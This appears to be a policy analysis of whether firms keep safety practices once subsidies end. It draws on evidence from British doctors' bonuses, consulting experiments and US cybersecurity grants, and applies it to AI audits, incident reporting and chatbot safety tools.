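Most payments for safety practices eventually stop, because the scheme ends or the government needs the money elsewhere. Chongqing's filing reward, for example, runs only until the end of 2027. Once the payments stop, each firm has to decide whether to continue the practice at its own expense.

### When a firm keeps a practice

Write *c* for what the practice costs the firm each year, and *b* for what it is worth to the firm each year once the firm has used it long enough to judge. The firm keeps the practice if

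*b* ≥ *c*.

The cost of setting the practice up does not appear, because the firm cannot get that money back by stopping.

Suppose a tool that monitors the travel agency's chatbot costs $30,000 to install and $5,000 a year to run, and saves the agency $8,000 a year in complaints. The agency would not buy it without a subsidy, because the net gain of $3,000 a year would take ten years to cover the installation. If the tool lasts five years, those gains are worth about $11,400 at a 10% discount rate, so a single payment of $19,000 is enough to persuade the agency to buy it. The agency then keeps using the tool without further payments, because switching it off would save $5,000 a year but lose $8,000. When the tool needs replacing after five years, the agency will probably go without one unless a new one costs much less than $30,000 to install.

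A yearly audit has no set-up cost, so its full cost recurs every year. Suppose it costs $40,000 each time and is worth only $15,000 to the agency, as a strict audit might be. The agency will buy the audit if the government pays it just over $25,000, and will drop it in the first year without a payment. The earlier audits were still worthwhile, since other people gained $60,000 from each one, but every further audit costs the government another $25,000.

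A one-third discount on repeat audits would not be enough to keep this agency, which would still have to pay about $26,700. A firm may also find that a practice is worth less than it had hoped.

Continued use of a practice after payments end can be misleading as evidence that the payments worked, because many of the firms that keep the practice may never have needed the payment to adopt it. Studies of what happens when payments stop are therefore much more informative when they include a comparison group of firms that were never paid.

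### Bonuses for doctors

Most of the evidence on what happens when payments end comes from British family doctors. In April 2004 the NHS introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid general practices for meeting more than 150 quality indicators, such as screening diabetic patients' feet or bringing patients' blood pressure under control. The payments at first provided 20% to 25% of a practice's income. The NHS dropped many of the indicators at the end of March 2014, and two years later Scotland abolished the payments altogether.

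*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of what happened when these payments started and stopped, including Minchin and colleagues' 2018 study of the 2014 withdrawal. It compared the quality that practices recorded with what the earlier trend predicted. One year after the payments began, the typical indicator was 6.1 percentage points better than predicted, but after three years it was only 0.7 points better. The table shows the typical change after the payments stopped.

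| Kind of care | Indicators studied | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex tasks, such as foot screening | 7 | −36.6 points | −46.1 points |
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | 7 | −16.0 points | −18.0 points |
| Patients' results, such as controlled blood pressure | 11 | −8.0 points | −12.7 points |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | 6 | −3.2 points | −2.8 points |
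| All | 31 | −10.7 points | −12.8 points |

Some of these losses are probably in record-keeping rather than care. A doctor who still examines a patient's feet but no longer ticks the box looks the same in the data as one who has stopped examining them. Figures for patients' results have the same problem, because the scheme counts an unrecorded blood pressure as a missed target. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend measuring such schemes independently instead of relying on the data that practices report to get paid.

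Scotland's decision allowed a better comparison, because England kept many of its payments. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that Scottish practices did worse than English ones on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 of 16 after three. The largest falls were in complex tasks that doctors record with a tick box, but control of blood pressure and blood sugar also worsened substantially. Rates of flu vaccination and of treatment with drugs to prevent blood clots in heart patients did not change.

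In England, the NHS removed payments for some health checks on people with serious mental illness and later restored them. Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, found that the number of patients getting the checks fell immediately when the payments were removed and rose immediately when they were restored.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, had a similar experience. It paid 35 outpatient facilities in Northern California for screening diabetic patients for eye disease, and stopped paying after five years. *Characterization and effectiveness of pay-for-performance in ophthalmology* summarises a study by Lester and colleagues (2010), which followed care for 2.5 million adults from 1999 to 2007 and found that screening declined once the payments ended. Ho and colleagues also mention two randomised trials, one of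 blood pressure care in the US and one of chlamydia screening in Australia, in which the improvements did not outlast the payments.

The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, is the main exception. Benzer and colleagues (2014) studied its care for heart attacks and related conditions, heart failure and pneumonia. The hospitals kept their improvements for up to three years after the payments stopped, according to *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care*, which reviewed the literature and found only nine papers on withdrawing payments. The hospitals may have permanently adopted new standards of care. Hysong and colleagues found that quality at the same organisation's outpatient clinics held steady or improved even on measures that no longer earned a payment, while the organisation went on collecting the data.

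A Swiss trial showed a mixture of the two patterns. *Long-Term Effects of Financial Incentives for General Practitioners on Quality Indicators* reports that the share of diabetic patients with healthy blood pressure kept rising for six months after a year of bonuses ended, by about 5% in all. It then fell by about 3% in the next six months, a decline that an evaluation six months after the payments ended would have missed. In a comparison group, whose doctors received feedback reports instead of bonuses, the share fell by 3% over the full two years.

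### Vouchers and free consultants

Creative Credits was a British lottery that gave firms £4,000 vouchers to spend on designers and other creative businesses. It ran in the Manchester area from September 2009 to October 2010. According to Roper, an economist who worked on the trial, 672 firms applied and 150 won. Each winner had to add £1,000 of its own.

In the six months after their projects, winners were significantly more likely than losers to have introduced new products or processes, and their sales grew faster. Nesta, the innovation foundation behind the trial, reported that neither difference was statistically significant after 12 months. But Innovation Growth Lab points out that the gap in average sales growth was larger at 12 months than at six. With only 150 winners, the trial could easily have missed a lasting effect on sales.

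The evidence that firms did not change their habits is more persuasive. Winning a voucher had no significant effect on whether firms planned to innovate in future or to work with creative businesses again. *Do voucher schemes matter in the long run?*, a short paper comparing the trial with a London scheme, warns against concluding that all such vouchers have only short-term effects, because the schemes differ so much in design and evaluation.

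Free management consulting for Indian textile firms had longer-lasting results. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers ran a randomised experiment with 28 plants in 17 firms, using a global consulting company to improve management. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants.

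The practices had also spread to other plants in the same firms, though rarely to other firms. Firms that received the full consulting package were also more likely to be using consultants years later, according to Innovation Growth Lab. Of these studies, this is the closest to evidence that firms will pay for a service they first received for free.

The firms most often blamed the lost practices on managers leaving and directors having too little time. A practice that is still worth its cost can disappear when the only person who knows how to run it leaves.

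### American cybersecurity grants

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 and set aside $1 billion over four years to protect the computer systems of American states, towns, schools and utilities. States had to pass on at least 80% of the money to local governments. The programme is a useful comparison for AI tooling because it paid organisations with little expertise to install protective software.

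Recipients had to pay 10% of the cost in the first year and 20% in the second. Their share rose each year to wean them off federal money, according to Government Technology. By raising the share, the funder can learn when a recipient will give up the practice, but this does not make the practice more valuable. If the travel agency had to pay 10% of a $40,000 audit, then 20%, then 40%, it would stop in the third year, when it would owe $16,000 for an audit still worth only $15,000 to it. Cutting the subsidy gradually helps only if the agency learns something during the extra years that makes it value the audit more.

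GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (April 2025) reports that the programme had spent about $172 million on 839 projects in 33 states and territories by August 2024. About $26 million went on equipment upgrades and login security, such as physical tokens, much of which recipients keep after the funding ends. About $65 million went on risk assessments, training, contractors and monitoring, which they mostly have to buy again. Another $75 million went on projects that combined several categories. The split between lasting and repeated purchases is approximate, since some of the equipment money paid for software that may need a subscription.

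GAO also asked officials in seven states and two territories how they would continue their projects. Officials from three states stressed that Congress needed to renew the programme. Others planned to use state or local money, or different federal grants. A town that keeps its security software by switching to another federal grant is still being subsidised.

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program's authority lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until 30 January 2026 and without money for new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025). *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Congress had still not renewed it. But recipients have four years to spend each award, so many projects were still running on earlier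 grants.

State officials told Congress in May 2026 what they expected to lose when the grants ended. Tennessee received about $21 million, which paid for security software on 89,684 computers and other devices and training for 21,236 local employees. Its chief information officer, Darby (2026), said that without new money local governments would lose the software, which needs a continuing subscription, and many could not keep their cybersecurity staff or outside technicians. New York's grants were buying more than 112,000 login tokens, which should keep working without a yearly fee, but Colin Ahern, the state's director of security and intelligence, still expected some grant-funded programmes to shut down. Both officials were asking for more money, so they had a reason to predict the worst, but their forecasts closely fit the view that adoption lasts when it doesn't depend on continued funding.

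The results were worse for a related subsidy that has already ended. For more than 20 years, federal money paid for free membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a non-profit service that warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled the funding in 2025, and the centre began charging fees. Eight months later, membership had fallen from 18,574 organisations to 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

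The share of members that chose to pay was lower than that 30%, because states had bought membership for 2,895 of the remaining organisations. About 2,700 others were local governments and similar bodies with their own memberships, and the centre was still giving 254 of the smallest free or discounted membership. So at most about 2,450 local bodies, 13% of the original membership, were paying the full fee themselves.

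Their reasons for leaving varied. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure also cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own cybersecurity programmes and decided membership was not worth the money. Some governments had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees arrived, so they might have stayed with more notice.

Governments may also be relying on the service less. In the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, a survey of state security chiefs, 24% said their state turned to the centre when responding to an attack, down from 57% in 2024. Cuts at the federal agencies may explain part of the drop, since states also reported turning less often to the Department of Homeland Security.

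Grant rules have made it harder for members to stay. In July 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) confirmed that governments could not use cybersecurity grants for membership fees that include security services, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The centre's parent organisation now advertises in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that grants can go towards membership. If membership recovers, an evaluator will have to separate members who pay with their own money from those who use another grant.

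### Why some practices lasted

A lot of the difference comes from whether a practice needs continued spending or work. New York's towns can keep their login tokens for free, but Tennessee's have to renew their security software. Foot screening, which takes a doctor's time at every check, fell by 46 points, while treatments fell by about 3. Repeating a prescription for a long-term drug probably takes less effort than deciding to stop it.

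Practices also seem to last longer when they become part of how an organisation works. The veterans' hospitals may have changed their standard treatment for everyone, and the Indian firms copied practices from one plant to another. An organisation that does only what a payment requires changes very little else, so it loses nothing by stopping when the payments end. The electronic records that American hospitals bought with federal money will probably last too, because a hospital that has moved its work onto them would find it expensive to go back to paper.

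Staff turnover matters most in small organisations. Some Tennessee towns had no technical staff and relied on outside technicians that the grants paid for. When the grants end, these towns lose both the tool and the technicians who knew how to use it.

Continued measurement helps less than the veterans' clinics suggest. Scotland also kept collecting quality data for three years after the payments ended, but recorded quality still fell. The difference may be that the veterans' clinics belong to the organisation that measures them, so their managers are accountable for bad results. Most British general practices are small businesses owned by their doctors, and after 2016 a Scottish practice lost nothing if it scored poorly.

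Nobody can tell whether adoption has lasted without measuring it. In Tennessee, 208 organisations completed a yearly security self-assessment in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and their average score rose by 19.2%. Grant recipients had to complete this assessment until FEMA dropped the requirement in 2026. Tennessee may now struggle to find out whether the gains last after the grants end, because the organisations that have let their protections lapse are the most likely to stop assessing themselves.

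These comparisons cover different countries, professions and measurement methods, and no experiment has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The evidence is strongest for recurring cost, because it explains differences within a single scheme as well as between schemes.

### Do payments weaken other motives?

Payments can crowd out non-financial motives as well as private spending. A doctor who screens patients from a sense of professional duty may come to see screening as paid work and stop when the pay stops. If that happens, the practice can end up less common than it was before the payments began.

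Suppose 20% of travel agencies buy audits before a subsidy and 60% buy them during it. If the share returns to 20% afterwards, the subsidy led to some extra audits and did no damage. If it falls to 10%, some agencies that used to buy audits for their own reasons have stopped. A subsidy has done damage if adoption ends up below its original level, or below the level among firms that were never offered the payment.

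The British data may be an example of this. Ho and colleagues compared the effects of starting and stopping the payments for 14 groups of indicators. After three years, the typical gain from starting was 1.4 points and the typical loss from stopping was 3.9 points. They suggest that the payments may have reduced doctors' own motivation to maintain quality.

The two figures are hard to compare, however. Care was already improving before 2004, so the gain includes only improvement beyond that trend, which leaves little room for a gain where scores were already high. Quality had levelled off by the time the payments stopped, so the whole fall counts as a loss. If practices had reached 90% by 2004 and would have reached 95% without the payments, a rise to 96% would count as a gain of 1 point. A later fall to 92% would count as a loss of 4 points, even though care would still be better than in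 2004.

Quality also slipped slightly on 19 indicators that never earned a payment, to about 1.9 points below the trend after three years. Doctors have limited time and may have given more of it to the paid tasks. This decline is a real drawback, but it happened while the payments were running.

The most direct evidence comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. In a study by Maini and colleagues, health workers at facilities that had lost their performance payments were less motivated than workers who had never received any. The lost income could have discouraged them, whatever they thought of the work before.

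No other study with an untreated group found that recipients did worse than that group after support ended. The Swiss doctors finished ahead of their comparison group, the Indian plants remained well ahead of theirs, and the Manchester firms were statistically indistinguishable from the firms that had lost the lottery. When support ends, people usually go back to roughly what they did before, which is disappointing for the payer but does no lasting harm.

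### Audits, incident reports and safety tools

Nobody has followed AI safety practices after a payment for them ended, so any forecast has to borrow from these other fields.

Audits look the most likely to lapse, because the full cost recurs with each one, as with foot screening, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the firm. The Manchester trial is the closest comparison, since each voucher paid for one project from an outside supplier. Firms that won a voucher were no more inclined to plan another project than firms that didn't.

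The changes that follow an audit could last longer. Suppose the auditor gives the travel agency its 300 test questions and the correct answers. An employee could put the questions to the chatbot whenever the model behind it changes. If this costs $2,000 a year in staff time and saves $5,000 in complaints, the agency will continue without a payment. This self-check would catch many of the same faults as an audit, but it would not replace one.

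An audit report alone may not be enough to start such a routine. Innovation Growth Lab concludes from the Indian experiment that small improvements prompted by a diagnosis may be less stable than large ones made with intensive help. A government with $40,000 to spend on each agency might therefore do better to pay for part of an audit and a few days of an engineer's time than for a full audit. The engineer should train two employees in case one leaves.

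If the government wants independent audits every year, it will probably have to pay every year or make them compulsory. A payment of just over $25,000 a year would keep the agency in the example buying them, provided the agency did not have to spend more than the year before to qualify. But permanent payments can frustrate both sides. British governments came to feel locked into paying doctors for a steady level of quality, while inflation reduced the value of the doctors' payments. A cheaper compromise is to pay for an audit every third year and whenever the agency moves to a new model.

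*Incident reporting* could lapse without anyone noticing. The agency might keep its complaints form and log, which cost little, but stop sending reports to the government, starting with the serious ones that expose it to claims. As with the British tick boxes, the payer would see only the number of reports fall.

The government should therefore keep collecting data from a second source, such as a public database of customer complaints, for several years after the payments end. England's maternity scheme still pays hospitals, so it provides no evidence yet on what happens when payments stop.

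Motivation may also matter more for reporting than for audits. An audit can be bought, but a report often starts with an employee who notices a false answer and chooses to mention it. If the agency gives staff a bonus for each report and later withdraws it, some may stop reporting, though the evidence for this is limited.

*Safety tooling* has the best chance of lasting, as long as most of its cost comes at the start. If an engineer has connected a filter to the agency's booking system and it costs little to run, the agency will probably keep it after the grant ends. A filter rented by the month is more like Tennessee's security software. In the monitoring example, the agency keeps the tool at $5,000 a year but would drop it if the supplier raised the price to $9,000. A government that pays for installation could require suppliers to fix their yearly price for three to five years.

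A tool can also stay switched on after it has stopped being useful. A filter set up for one model may miss the mistakes of the next, and an agency with no engineer may never adjust it. Counting the agencies that still have the filter would then overstate how well adoption has lasted. A better check is to send each agency's chatbot a few questions the filter should block, a year or two after the last payment, and see how many get through.
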